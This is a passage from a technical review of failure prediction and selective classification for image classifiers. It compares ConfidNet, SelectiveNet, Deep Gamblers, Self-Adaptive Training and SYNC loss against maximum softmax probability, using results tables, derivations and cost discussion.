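An image classifier has an encoder, which turns the image into features, and final layers, which turn the features into class probabilities. ConfidNet passes the encoder's features through five fully connected layers. A sigmoid then produces a confidence score $c(x)$ between 0 and 1.

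1. In the first stage, the whole classifier stays frozen and only ConfidNet's own layers train. For $N$ training images with labels $y_i$, they minimise the squared loss $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bigl(c(x_i) - \sigma_{y_i}(x_i)\bigr)^2$, where $\sigma_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the TCP of image $i$.
2. In the second stage, ConfidNet gets its own copy of the encoder, and the copy trains together with the added layers on the same loss. The original encoder still serves the classifier, so the predictions do not change.

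*Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Corbière, 2022), the thesis version of this work, gives the training settings. The first stage lasts 100 epochs and uses the same random image distortions as the classifier's training. The second lasts a few epochs, at a learning rate of one millionth or less, with dropout switched off so that the copy stays close to the original. ConfidNet's depth matters little, and on SVHN three layers were enough to beat MSP.

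Because the classifier never changes, none of ConfidNet's gains can come from better accuracy.

### The 2019 results

Corbière and colleagues tested ConfidNet on five datasets. Four are for image classification: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The fifth, CamVid, contains road scenes for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. For CamVid, ConfidNet uses convolutions instead of fully connected layers and gives each pixel its own confidence score.

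The main measure was AUPR-Error, the area under the precision-recall curve with errors as positives. To compute it, one flags predictions from least to most confident. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of all errors flagged so far. A random ranking has an AUPR-Error roughly equal to the classifier's error rate, so values are comparable only when they come from the same classifier.

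The table also gives failure AUROC and the share of errors that a system accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of correct predictions. All values are percentages.

| Dataset and network | AUPR-Error, MSP / ConfidNet | AUROC, MSP / ConfidNet | Errors accepted, MSP / ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 37.70 / 57.37 | 97.13 / 97.83 | 14.87 / 11.79 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 35.05 / 45.89 | 98.63 / 98.82 | 5.56 / 3.33 |
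| SVHN, small convolutional | 48.18 / 50.72 | 93.20 / 93.44 | 31.28 / 28.58 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 45.36 / 49.94 | 91.53 / 92.12 | 47.50 / 44.94 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 71.99 / 73.68 | 85.67 / 86.28 | 67.86 / 62.96 |
| CamVid, SegNet | 48.53 / 50.51 | 84.42 / 85.02 | 63.87 / 61.52 |

ConfidNet beat MSP in every row and on every measure, but the size of the gain varied widely by measure. AUPR-Error rose by 1.7 to 19.7 points, while AUROC rose by at most 0.7. When errors are rare, AUPR-Error depends mostly on the least confident predictions, where a few correct ones among the errors reduce precision sharply. A system also rejects these predictions first. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet's risk-coverage curve improved most between 80% and 95% coverage.

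Some of the gains come from very few images. Luo, Wong and colleagues (2021) reused the small MNIST network in *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss* and reported its accuracy as 99.10%, or 90 errors among 10,000 test images. The drop from 5.56% to 3.33% in the table therefore means that the number of accepted errors fell from five to three.

*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020), a journal extension, repeats the classification experiments five times and reports averages. On the same MNIST network, the share of accepted errors was 5.53% for MSP and 5.32% for ConfidNet, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. The AUPR-Error gains were larger relative to that variation. On CIFAR-10, the average rose from 48.37 with MSP to 53.72 with ConfidNet, and both scores had a standard deviation below 0.7.

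The extension also reports AURC, multiplied by 1,000. ConfidNet lowered it from 12.66 to 11.78 on CIFAR-10 and from 113.23 to 108.46 on CIFAR-100. The drop on SVHN, from 5.58 to 5.51, is within the variation between runs.

Both papers also compare ConfidNet with two other scores. Trust Score, by Jiang and colleagues, compares an input's distance to training examples of the predicted class with its distance to those of the nearest other class. In the 2019 paper, Trust Score beat MSP on AUPR-Error for both MNIST networks but did worse on the other four benchmarks. Monte Carlo dropout, with 100 passes per image, came closer to ConfidNet. In the extension, it had the best AURC on CIFAR-100 (101.41), although Corbière and colleagues describe ConfidNet as better in every setting. AURC also depends on accuracy, and averaging many passes can change the predictions as well as the ranking.

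### What the copied encoder costs

Corbière and colleagues (2019) say that ConfidNet is as fast as the original segmentation network. They were comparing it with Trust Score, which was so slow on CamVid that they could test it on only a small sample of pixels. Their description fits ConfidNet after the first stage of training, when it reuses features that the classifier has already computed and adds only a few small layers.

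It does not fit the second stage. A copied encoder with different weights produces different features, so each image must pass through two encoders. In the extension, Corbière and colleagues state that fine-tuning doubles the computational complexity. The CamVid result in the 2019 table, 50.51, also belongs to the fine-tuned version, because Corbière lists the same figure as the score after fine-tuning.

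Luo and colleagues measured 1.64 milliseconds per image for a classifier and 1.53 for a separate confidence network, and point out that the two can run in parallel. The system then takes about as long to answer as the classifier alone, though it does roughly twice the computation.

The next table shows how much AUPR-Error the copied encoder adds. It combines the averages for MSP with Corbière's figures before and after fine-tuning.

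| Dataset and network | MSP | ConfidNet, frozen features | ConfidNet, copied encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 47.25 | 58.42 | 59.72 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 36.08 | 44.54 | 45.45 |
| SVHN | 46.20 | 48.49 | 48.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.37 | 50.18 | 53.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.30 | 71.30 | 73.55 |
| CamVid | 48.53 | 50.12 | 50.51 |

The faster version accounted for at least 80% of the gain on MNIST, SVHN and CamVid, but only about a third on CIFAR-10, and it did no better than MSP on CIFAR-100. So the remark about speed doesn't apply to the system that produced the best CIFAR results.

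If there is enough compute to run a second encoder, a fairer baseline is an ensemble of two classifiers, which takes about as much compute as ConfidNet. Corbière averaged the predictions of two networks and used the MSP of the average. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet had a higher AUPR-Error than the ensemble (54.00 against 48.81) and a barely higher AUROC (92.39 against 92.26). It also did better on the other classification benchmarks. But an ensemble usually makes fewer errors to begin with, and neither measure accounts for that.

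In the extension, Corbière and colleagues used ConfidNet to adapt a segmentation network from video-game street scenes to photographs of real streets. They avoided fine-tuning here because a second encoder would need too much memory. The segmentation network labels the photographs, ConfidNet selects the pixels with the highest confidence, and a new network trains on the labels of those pixels. With a plain ConfidNet, the new network scored 47.6 on mean intersection over union, a measure of how well predicted regions match the true ones. This was below the 48.6 of the best earlier method in their comparison, which chose pixels by entropy. The score rose to 49.9 when ConfidNet also combined information at several image scales and was trained to produce similar confidence maps for game images and photographs.

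### Too few errors to learn from

Any learned failure-prediction module needs examples of failure, and an accurate classifier provides few. Like DeVries and Taylor's confidence branch, ConfidNet learns little from training images that the classifier has memorised, because the true class probability (TCP) for those images is always close to 1.

Training ConfidNet on held-out data could help, because the classifier has not memorised those examples. Corbière and colleagues tried this with the 10% of each training set that they had kept aside, and compared the resulting AUPR-Error with that of the usual version.

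| Dataset and network | Trained on training set | Trained on held-out set | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 57.34 | 33.41 | 37.70 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 43.94 | 34.22 | 35.05 |
| SVHN | 50.72 | 47.96 | 48.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.94 | 48.93 | 45.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.68 | 73.85 | 71.99 |
| CamVid | 50.28 | 50.15 | 48.53 |

On MNIST and SVHN, the held-out version did worse than MSP. A held-out tenth of MNIST has 6,000 images, and a classifier with accuracy above 97% makes fewer than 180 errors on them.

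Training ConfidNet on held-out data stops hurting when the held-out set contains about as many classifier errors as the training set. On CIFAR-100, the classifier was 95.56% accurate on its 45,000 training images and 65.96% accurate on the 5,000 held-out images, so it made about 2,000 errors on the training images and 1,700 on the held-out ones. The two versions of ConfidNet scored almost the same.

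A larger held-out set would contain more errors, but it would leave fewer images for training the classifier and make it less accurate. The extension lists the shortage of errors as a limitation and suggests creating more of them artificially, for instance by heavily distorting the training images. As with DeVries and Taylor's branch, these errors may not be typical of those in real use.

Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021) argue in *DOCTOR* that a well-trained classifier is very unlikely to make enough errors for training a good detector, so they compute their score from the softmax outputs instead.

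The shortage also affects the choice of target. ConfidNet could instead be trained to predict whether the classifier is right, with a target of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for an error. On CIFAR-10, this target gave an AUPR-Error of 47.95, against 49.94 for TCP. A loss that trains the network to rank correct predictions above wrong ones did worse still, at 44.04. In AUROC, TCP and the right/wrong target differed by only 0.18 points.

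Corbière and colleagues think TCP works better than a right/wrong target because it carries more detail. A right/wrong target is 1 for every correct prediction, while TCP might be 0.99 for a clear case and 0.6 for a close call. Because TCP equals MSP on correct predictions, ConfidNet spends most of its training learning to reproduce MSP, and only the few errors give it a different target.

### What the regression converges to

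More data would ease the shortage, but it would not make TCP the ideal target. Suppose ConfidNet had unlimited fresh examples, which the classifier had never trained on. For an input $x$, let $P(k \mid x)$ be the true probability of class $k$ and $\sigma_k(x)$ the classifier's softmax probability. If ConfidNet outputs $c$, its expected squared loss on $x$ is

$$\sum_k P(k \mid x)\,\bigl(c - \sigma_k(x)\bigr)^2$$

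Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives the best output:

$$c^*(x) = \sum_k P(k \mid x)\,\sigma_k(x)$$

This is the average TCP over the possible labels of $x$. If the softmax is exact, so that $\sigma_k(x) = P(k \mid x)$, it becomes $\sum_k \sigma_k(x)^2$, which gives the same ranking as the negative Gini index because the two differ only by a constant of 1. A perfectly trained ConfidNet would then reproduce a score that one line of code can compute from the logits. Granese and colleagues propose the same sum of squares as a post-hoc score.

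But when the softmax is exact, Chow's rule says that MSP is already the best score. The sum of squares can rank predictions differently, and therefore worse:

| Softmax probabilities | Chance of being right (MSP) | Ideal ConfidNet output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The second prediction is more likely to be right but gets the lower ConfidNet score, because its remaining probability is spread over two other classes. This cannot happen in binary classification, where the sum of squares always rises with MSP.

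A right/wrong target would rank these two predictions correctly. With unlimited data, a network trained on it converges to $P(\hat{y}(x) \mid x)$, the quantity that Chow's rule requires. But this target gives a poor training signal until errors are plentiful. TCP gives a useful signal even when errors are few, though it converges to a slightly wrong quantity.

ConfidNet can improve on MSP when the softmax probabilities are wrong. In the earlier two-class example, two groups of inputs share an MSP of 0.9 but have accuracies of 95% and 70%. The ideal ConfidNet output is $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86$ for the first group and 0.66 for the second, so a threshold can separate them.

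Even then, some of the classifier's overconfidence carries over into the target. An input with an MSP of 0.99 and a true accuracy of 80% has an ideal output of 0.79. One with an MSP of 0.8 and a true accuracy of 90% has an ideal output of 0.74, although its prediction is more likely to be correct.

ConfidNet's gains over MSP must therefore come either from chance or from softmax mistakes that can be detected from the features. The frozen version uses the same features as the classifier's final layers, so it can improve on MSP only by using information in those features that the final layers do not use. A copied encoder can also learn new features from the image. This would explain why copying the encoder helped so much on the CIFAR datasets, though the experiments do not test this directly.

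The derivation also shows that ConfidNet's output differs from the chance that a prediction is right. With exact softmax probabilities of (0.7, 0.3), that chance is 0.7, but the ideal output is 0.58. Corbière measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which was smaller for ConfidNet than for MSP on CIFAR-100 (15.6 points against 22.4) but larger on SVHN (1.1 against 0.5). Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number, reduced the CIFAR-100 gap to 5.2 points.

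### ImageNet, and a classifier with plenty of errors

Luo and colleagues tested whether such targets work on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images. They used two pretrained classifiers, a Vision Transformer (ViT) with 83.9% accuracy and a ResNet-50 with 68.7%, and trained a separate network of either type to predict the classifier's failures. They compared TCP with a right/wrong target and with their own steep slope loss, which also uses right/wrong labels but has separate settings for how strongly to penalise the failure predictor's mistakes on correct and on wrong classifications. The table shows failure AUROC as a percentage, where 50 is chance.

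| Confidence network, classifier | Right/wrong target | TCP | Steep slope loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ViT | 51.6 | 60.1 | 73.7 |
| ViT, ResNet-50 | 51.2 | 66.2 | 74.3 |
| ResNet-50, ViT | 53.4 | 55.6 | 64.3 |
| ResNet-50, ResNet-50 | 52.4 | 62.7 | 67.9 |

TCP again beat the ordinary right/wrong target, but its scores were poor. The test put TCP at a disadvantage, because Luo and colleagues trained each confidence network for a single epoch, with settings they had tuned for other losses. They also did not report ImageNet results for MSP, the baseline that needs no extra training, so it is unclear whether even the steep slope loss beat it. These results show that TCP learned little on a short schedule, but they do not show that it cannot scale.

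Luo and colleagues also report that TCP classifies nearly every ImageNet error as trustworthy. This result depends on their threshold, because they count an error as detected only if the estimated TCP is below $1/K$. On ImageNet that is 0.001, and a regression output is rarely that low. By the same rule, ConfidNet detects no errors on CIFAR-10, even though its AUROC there is 92.12. A threshold chosen on held-out data would avoid the problem.

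Errors are much less scarce for CLIP, a model that labels an image by comparing it with written class names and needs no training on the dataset in question. CLIP's accuracy averaged 62.7% over 13 datasets in *ViLU*, where Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025), including ConfidNet co-designer Nicolas Thome, trained failure predictors for it. On ImageNet, the right/wrong target gave an AUROC of 88.6, against 84.8 for a squared-loss regression on the same inputs. This reverses the 2019 result and fits the trade-off between the two targets.

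ViLU's network receives CLIP's representations of the image, the predicted class name and the other candidate class names. ConfidNet-style predictors receive only the image. On ImageNet, their AUROC was 78.7, while CLIP's equivalent of MSP scored 80.8. Adding the predicted class name to the image raised the predictor's AUROC to 88.8. An image-only predictor has no direct information about which class CLIP chose, and this seems to matter a lot with 1,000 similar classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the image-only predictor easily beat MSP (96.6 against 89.9).

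This comparison is uneven because the failure predictors trained on labels from each dataset and CLIP did not. Lafon and colleagues also trained ViLU on 12 million captioned web images and tested it on 12 other datasets without further training. At a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, ViLU accepted 68.6% of errors on average, against 70.5% for MSP and 89.1% for the image-only predictor. Most of ViLU's advantage therefore depended on labels from the dataset it was tested on.

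### The four costs

ConfidNet's costs depend on whether it keeps a copy of the encoder.

| Cost | Frozen features | Copied encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the classifier | None | None |
| Held-out labels | To select the best version and set the threshold | The same |
| Added parameters | Five small layers | Five small layers and a second encoder |
| Added computation per input | Small | Roughly one more forward pass |

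ConfidNet can learn from the classifier's own training images, so it needs few held-out labels. Corbière used the held-out 10% to select the ConfidNet with the best AUPR-Error, and a threshold with a guarantee would strictly need another held-out set. Both versions of ConfidNet also need the classifier's internal features, and the version with the copied encoder needs the classifier's weights. ConfidNet therefore can't be used with a model available only through an interface that returns class probabilities, where MSP still works.

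## Selection heads and abstention outputs, and what happens when they are discarded

ConfidNet leaves the classifier unchanged. Three other designs build abstention into the classifier's training, in the hope that a network allowed to decline some images will become better at the rest. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, compare this to an exam in which students choose five of ten questions to answer. Alice studies only the five easiest topics while Bob studies all ten, so Alice will probably get the better grade.

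Each design adds an output for deciding when to abstain. Later work tested whether that output is useful by discarding it and ranking the same predictions by maximum softmax probability (MSP).

### SelectiveNet's selection head

SelectiveNet has a shared body and three sets of output layers, called heads. The prediction head gives class probabilities. The selection head gives a number $g$ between 0 and 1, which serves as the confidence score. An auxiliary head also predicts the class, but only during training.

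The user picks a target coverage $c$. For a batch of images with classification losses $\ell_i$ and selection values $g_i$, the loss on the first two heads is

$$\frac{\sum_i \ell_i \, g_i}{\sum_i g_i} + \lambda \max(0,\; c - \bar{g})^2$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the average of the $g_i$. The fraction is a soft version of selective risk, and the penalty (with $\lambda = 32$) applies when the average selection value drops below the target.

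The derivative of the fraction $r$ with respect to $g_i$ is $(\ell_i - r)/\sum_j g_j$, so training raises $g$ on images with a loss below $r$ and lowers it on the others. If the losses are fixed and the average of $g$ stays at $c$, $r is smallest when $g$ is 1 on the share $c$ of images with the lowest losses and 0 on the rest. The loss therefore trains $g$ to separate these two groups at a single coverage, but not to rank images within either group. That is why Geifman and El-Yaniv train a separate model for each target coverage.

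Images with a low $g$ also contribute little to training the prediction head. According to Geifman and El-Yaniv, without the auxiliary head the network would focus on a fraction $c$ of the training set before learning useful low-level features, and would overfit to the wrong images. The auxiliary loss weights all images equally and makes up half of the total loss.

The penalty controls coverage only loosely. A CIFAR-10 model trained for 75% coverage answered 80.2% of the test images. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct this by resetting the threshold on held-out images, which can be unlabeled because coverage doesn't depend on labels.

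Resetting the threshold also lets one model be used at several coverages. On CIFAR-10, a model trained for 90% coverage had an error of 0.79% with its threshold reset for 80%, against 0.86% for a model trained for 80%. At 70% coverage, its error was 0.51%, against 0.32% for a model trained for 70%. So training for the exact coverage seems to matter only when the training and target coverages are far apart.

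### An extra class for abstaining

The other two designs add one class to the softmax, which stands for abstention. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treat each image as a horse race. The network splits one unit of money among the classes and a reserve. Money on the correct class pays back $o$ times the stake, money on other classes is lost, and the reserve comes back unchanged. If the network bets $p_y$ on the correct class and keeps $p_a$, it ends with $o\,p_y + p_a$. Training maximises the logarithm of this sum, which is the same as minimising

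$$-\log\left(p_y + \frac{p_a}{o}\right)$$

The payoff $o$ has to lie between 1 and the number of classes. With a lower payoff the best strategy is never to bet, and with a higher one it is to keep no reserve.

Liu and colleagues mention that the ideal reserve follows from a standard optimisation argument. For payoffs above 1 and up to 2, the answer is simple. Let $q$ be the true probability of the likeliest class. Then

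$$p_a^* = \frac{o\,(1-q)}{o-1} \quad \text{if } q > \frac{1}{o}, \qquad p_a^* = 1 \text{ otherwise}$$

With $o = 2$, the ideal reserve is 0.2 at $q = 0.9$ and 0.8 at $q = 0.6$. It falls steadily as $q$ rises above $1/o$, so it ranks those images in the order that Chow's rule requires. The ideal network also places its whole bet on one class. Deleting the reserve and rescaling the remaining probabilities would therefore give the top class a probability of 1 on every image that the network bet on, and MSP could not rank those images. In theory, the abstention output should be a much better score than MSP.

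Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, use the network's own earlier predictions to decide which images deserve abstention. Training begins with the ordinary loss. After that, the code keeps a running average $t$ of the probability that the network gives to each training image's label. The average starts at 1, and the loss for the image is

$$-t \log p_y - (1 - t) \log p_a$$

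For a fixed $t$, this loss is lowest at $p_y = t$ and $p_a = 1 - t$. The abstention output therefore learns one minus an averaged true-class probability, which is close to one minus ConfidNet's target. When $t$ is below 1, the loss also no longer pushes $p_y$ all the way to 1, so the network is under less pressure to memorise its hardest images.

Huang and colleagues collected the published CIFAR-10 results for all three designs. The table gives the error rate among answered images, in per cent.

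| Coverage | Plain network, MSP | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-Adaptive Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.12 | 6.05 |
| 95% | 4.55 | 4.16 | 3.49 | 3.37 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.19 | 1.93 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.34 |

SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training all beat the plain network at most coverages. But Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training also beat it at 100% coverage, where the confidence score has no effect because no inputs are rejected. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of a better classifier from that of a possibly better confidence score. SelectiveNet's 6.79 at 100% coverage appears to be the plain network's figure, since Geifman and El-Yaniv trained SelectiveNet only for coverages from 70% to 95%.

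### Ranking the same predictions by MSP

Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better Selective Classification*, trained each design with its own loss and then ranked the same network's predictions twice, once by the design's own output and once by maximum softmax probability (MSP). For the two designs with an abstention class, they dropped that class's logit and took the softmax over the rest.

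Their main test used ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and averaged results over three training runs. In each pair below, the first error rate comes from the design's own output and the second from MSP.

| Coverage | Plain network, MSP | SelectiveNet, own / MSP | Deep Gamblers, own / MSP | Self-Adaptive Training, own / MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.32 | 13.77 | 13.49 | 13.58 |
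| 90% | 8.96 | 9.44 / 7.89 | 8.42 / 8.11 | 8.80 / 8.04 |
| 80% | 4.99 | 6.00 / 4.47 | 5.21 / 4.52 | 5.20 / 4.46 |
| 70% | 2.83 | 3.38 / 2.21 | 3.30 / 2.58 | 2.71 / 2.33 |
| 50% | 1.08 | 1.05 / 0.85 | 1.55 / 1.31 | 1.18 / 0.88 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 1.04 / 0.64 | 1.09 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 0.59 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 99.00 / 99.00 | 0.80 / 0.53 | 0.32 / 0.12 |

MSP had the lower error in every pair except SelectiveNet's at 10% coverage. The classifier is identical within each pair, so the whole difference comes from the ranking. At 80% coverage, where the system answers 4,000 of the 5,000 test images, switching SelectiveNet from its selection head to MSP cuts errors from 240 to about 179.

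At 80% coverage, an ordinary classifier with MSP had an error of 4.99%, lower than any of the three designs using its own abstention output. Selecting with those outputs therefore lost more accuracy than the better classifiers had gained. At 90% coverage, however, Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training beat the ordinary classifier even with their own outputs.

At 10% coverage, SelectiveNet has 99% error, the same as random guessing among 100 classes. Selecting by MSP cannot help because the prediction head itself has failed. Feng and colleagues suspect the loss, which barely penalizes a model with such a low coverage target for ignoring most of its training images.

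The results on other datasets mostly agree. On Food-101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes, MSP lowered Self-Adaptive Training's error at 80% coverage from 7.99% to 6.57%. On Stanford Cars, which covers 196 car models, MSP lowered the error at 80% coverage only from 26.86% to 26.39%, less than the variation between runs, but at 50% coverage the error fell from 11.59% to 10.25%.

The exception is CIFAR-10, where Deep Gamblers' own output had a slightly lower error rate than MSP at 80% coverage (0.81% against 0.85%) and at 70% (0.30% against 0.43%). This is weak evidence either way, because the gap at 70% is only 21 errors against 30, and the listed standard deviations are all 0.00, which suggests a single run.

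Feng and colleagues argue that MSP outperforms the reserve, despite the theory in the reserve's favour, because an extra output has its own parameters, which can fail on new images even when the classifier does well. They show photographs that SelectiveNet's head accepted although the prediction was unconfident and wrong, and others that it rejected although the prediction was confident and right. The shortage of training errors, which also limited ConfidNet, probably contributes too.

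Liu and colleagues partly anticipated this in 2019, when they wrote that the real benefit came from a better hidden representation and that the learned rejection score was not the core of their method.

### How much of the gain is accuracy?

Feng and colleagues conclude that these designs do well because they train classifiers that generalise better. On ImageNet-100 at full coverage, the plain network was 85.68% accurate, SelectiveNet 86.23%, Self-Adaptive Training 86.40% and Deep Gamblers 86.51%.

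Those are small differences, and a rough calculation shows how much they could affect the error at lower coverage. Suppose the scores of right and wrong predictions follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to reproduce the plain network's 4.99% error at 80% coverage. If the spacing stays the same and the full-coverage error drops from 14.32% to the 13.58% of Self-Adaptive Training, the error at 80% coverage falls to about 4.6%. The measured value with MSP was 4.46%. At 70% coverage, the same calculation lowers the error from 2.83% to about 2.6%, compared with a measured 2.33%.

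On this estimate, accuracy accounts for roughly 70% of the gain at 80% coverage and a bit less than half at 70% coverage. The rest could come from better ranking by MSP, because these losses also change the class probabilities. It could also be noise, as the standard deviations are 0.13 and 0.19 points.

A more accurate classifier does not always make fewer errors at low coverage. Deep Gamblers had the most accurate classifier of the four, yet with MSP it made more errors than the plain network at 50% coverage and below. The numbers are tiny, though, with a gap of about five images at 30% coverage.

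So the case against the selection mechanisms is strong, and the case that better classifiers explain all the rest is weaker.

### Better training without an extra output

If the benefit comes from training, one can look for it directly by changing the loss. Feng and colleagues added a small multiple of the softmax entropy to the loss. This term comes from semi-supervised learning, where it helps a network learn from unlabelled data. Minimising it pushes the network towards confident predictions on every image.

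On ImageNet-100, adding the entropy term to Self-Adaptive Training with MSP lowered the error from 4.46% to 3.90% at 80% coverage and from 0.88% to 0.62% at 50% coverage. On Stanford Cars, the error at 80% coverage fell from 26.39% to 20.87%, but the full-coverage error also fell, from 37.68% to 32.49%, so much of the gain comes from better overall accuracy. On Food-101, the error at 80% coverage did not change. The paper's tables include the entropy term only in combination with Self-Adaptive Training, so it is unclear how much it would help an ordinary classifier.

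Pushing confidence up helps even though people often complain that networks are overconfident. Many training methods instead lower confidence to improve calibration, and *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested how they affect the ranking. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. Focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies well.

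The table shows results for a 110-layer network, with MSP as the score throughout. AUROC is failure AUROC in per cent, and AURC is multiplied by 1,000.

| Training | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 AURC | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.76 | 9.94 | 85.00 | 93.90 |
| Mixup | 86.93 | 15.05 | 84.03 | 95.03 |
| Label smoothing | 81.89 | 24.50 | 82.85 | 111.18 |
| Focal loss | 90.70 | 10.70 | 84.22 | 96.60 |
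| Flat minima (SAM and SWA) | 93.76 | 5.57 | 87.24 | 69.51 |

On CIFAR-10, mixup narrowed the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 4.14 to 2.97 points, but it also lowered failure AUROC by almost four points. Label smoothing lowered failure AUROC by almost nine. Two other methods, one that penalises large logits and one that makes predictions within a class more alike, also did worse than ordinary training on this network.

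Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that these methods lower confidence on all images, including those the network gets right. This brings average confidence closer to accuracy but erases information about which images are hard. Some downloadable pretrained classifiers are similarly underconfident.

Mixup did lower AURC on three of four networks trained on CIFAR-100, for instance from 51.97 to 50.54 on a WideResNet. But on two of those three, it raised excess AURC, which is AURC minus the score of a perfect ranking. Mixup made those two classifiers more accurate but worse at ranking their predictions by confidence.

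The last row of the table is Zhu and colleagues' own proposal, which aims for flat minima, settings of the weights where small changes barely affect the loss. A prediction that stays the same under such changes needs a good margin over the other classes, so they guessed that flat minima would widen the confidence gap between right and wrong predictions. They combined two known techniques, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for the worst nearby weights at each step and lowers the loss there, and stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages the weights from many points in training.

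The combination beat ordinary training in AUROC and AURC on all four architectures and both CIFAR datasets. It also did better on CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, where the 110-layer network's failure AUROC rose from 79.45 to 84.72. Part of the reason may be a kind of overfitting that Zhu and colleagues noticed, in which failure AUROC falls late in ordinary training while test accuracy keeps rising. Flat-minima training largely removes that decline.

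In a follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that popular methods for detecting out-of-distribution images also often harm failure prediction, again because they make correct predictions less confident. That fits the mixed results of DeVries and Taylor's confidence branch.

### SYNC loss, a defence of the selection head

The strongest reply to Feng and colleagues came in 2026. Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, agree that SelectiveNet's head often contradicts the softmax. They too blame the shortage of training errors, but instead of discarding the head, they use MSP to guide it, by adding this term to SelectiveNet's loss:

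$$\mu \,\bigl(g(x) - \text{MSP}(x)^{\gamma}\bigr)^2$$

The term pulls $g$ towards MSP and the class probabilities towards $g$. The weight $\mu$ sets the strength of this pull, and the exponent $\gamma$ sets how fast the target for $g$ falls as MSP drops below 1.

The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Dataset and coverage | SelectiveNet, own / MSP | Deep Gamblers, MSP | SYNC, own / MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
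| ImageNet-100, 80% | 11.42 / 11.25 | 11.81 | 10.61 / 11.41 |
| ImageNet-100, 50% | 5.51 / 4.51 | 6.17 | 3.25 / 5.60 |
| ImageNet-100, 20% | 4.37 / 0.93 | 2.67 | 1.27 / 2.33 |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 14.41 / 12.25 | 12.49 | 13.06 / 11.73 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 10.38 / 4.18 | 4.40 | 3.96 / 3.52 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 9.75 / 1.15 | 1.45 | 1.10 / 1.00 |

On ImageNet-100, SYNC's selection head did better than both older designs at every coverage from 30% to 90%, even when those designs used MSP, but SelectiveNet with MSP was better at 10% and 20%. On CIFAR-100, the head did better than SelectiveNet with MSP at coverages below 70% but worse from 70% to 90%, where many real systems would operate. The results on Stanford Cars were close at every coverage.

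In the 50% row for ImageNet-100, $g$ had an error of 3.25%, while MSP on the same network had 5.60%. If $g$ matched its target exactly, it would rank images just as MSP does, so the head carried information that MSP lacked. This is a counterexample to the view that a selection head adds nothing useful. But SYNC's MSP also had a higher error than SelectiveNet's (4.51%), so the training seems to have damaged the softmax ranking on this dataset, which makes the head look better by comparison.

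The experiments also leave out the most important baseline, an ordinary network with MSP. Mishra and colleagues report a plain classifier only at full coverage, so their tables don't show whether SYNC's head beats this baseline. In Feng and colleagues' test, an ordinary network with MSP beat all three abstention outputs at 80% coverage. Self-Adaptive Training is missing as well.

Some of the older designs may have been poorly tuned. In Mishra and colleagues' ImageNet-100 runs, Deep Gamblers' own abstention output barely separated correct predictions from wrong ones. Error fell only from 20.78% at full coverage to 18.85% at 50%, whereas in Feng and colleagues' version error fell from 13.49% to 1.55%.

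SYNC also needs careful tuning. On CIFAR-100 at 60% coverage, the head's error was 6.22% with $\gamma = 0.5$, 8.90% with $\gamma = 1$ and 12.83% with $\gamma = 2.5$. The CIFAR-100 figures in the table use $\gamma = 0.5$ for the head and 2.5 for MSP, so they come from two different networks.

### What these methods cost

Every method in this section requires retraining the classifier, which takes by far the most time. On an older graphics card, Feng and colleagues needed two days to train a model on ImageNet-100 with Deep Gamblers or Self-Adaptive Training, and 2.75 days for each SelectiveNet. Training nine SelectiveNets, for coverages from 10% to 90%, would take about 25 days.

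Tuning can multiply the computation needed for training. Liu and colleagues trained 40 networks on CIFAR-10 to search payoffs from 2 to 9.8 in steps of 0.2. With payoffs below 6.3, the network learned to abstain on everything unless it first trained with the ordinary loss for 100 epochs. SAM adds a second gradient calculation to each training step, while SWA and the entropy term add little computation.

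The abstention outputs learn from the training set, so training them requires no held-out labels. Choosing a payoff, an exponent or an entropy weight does require held-out labels, as does setting a threshold for a fixed risk.

Selection heads and abstention outputs add few parameters and little computation. Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training each add one output, and SelectiveNet's selection head has a single hidden layer of 512 units in its image experiments. All three produce their score in the same forward pass as the prediction. Anyone already using one of them can switch to MSP without retraining by changing the score and resetting the threshold.

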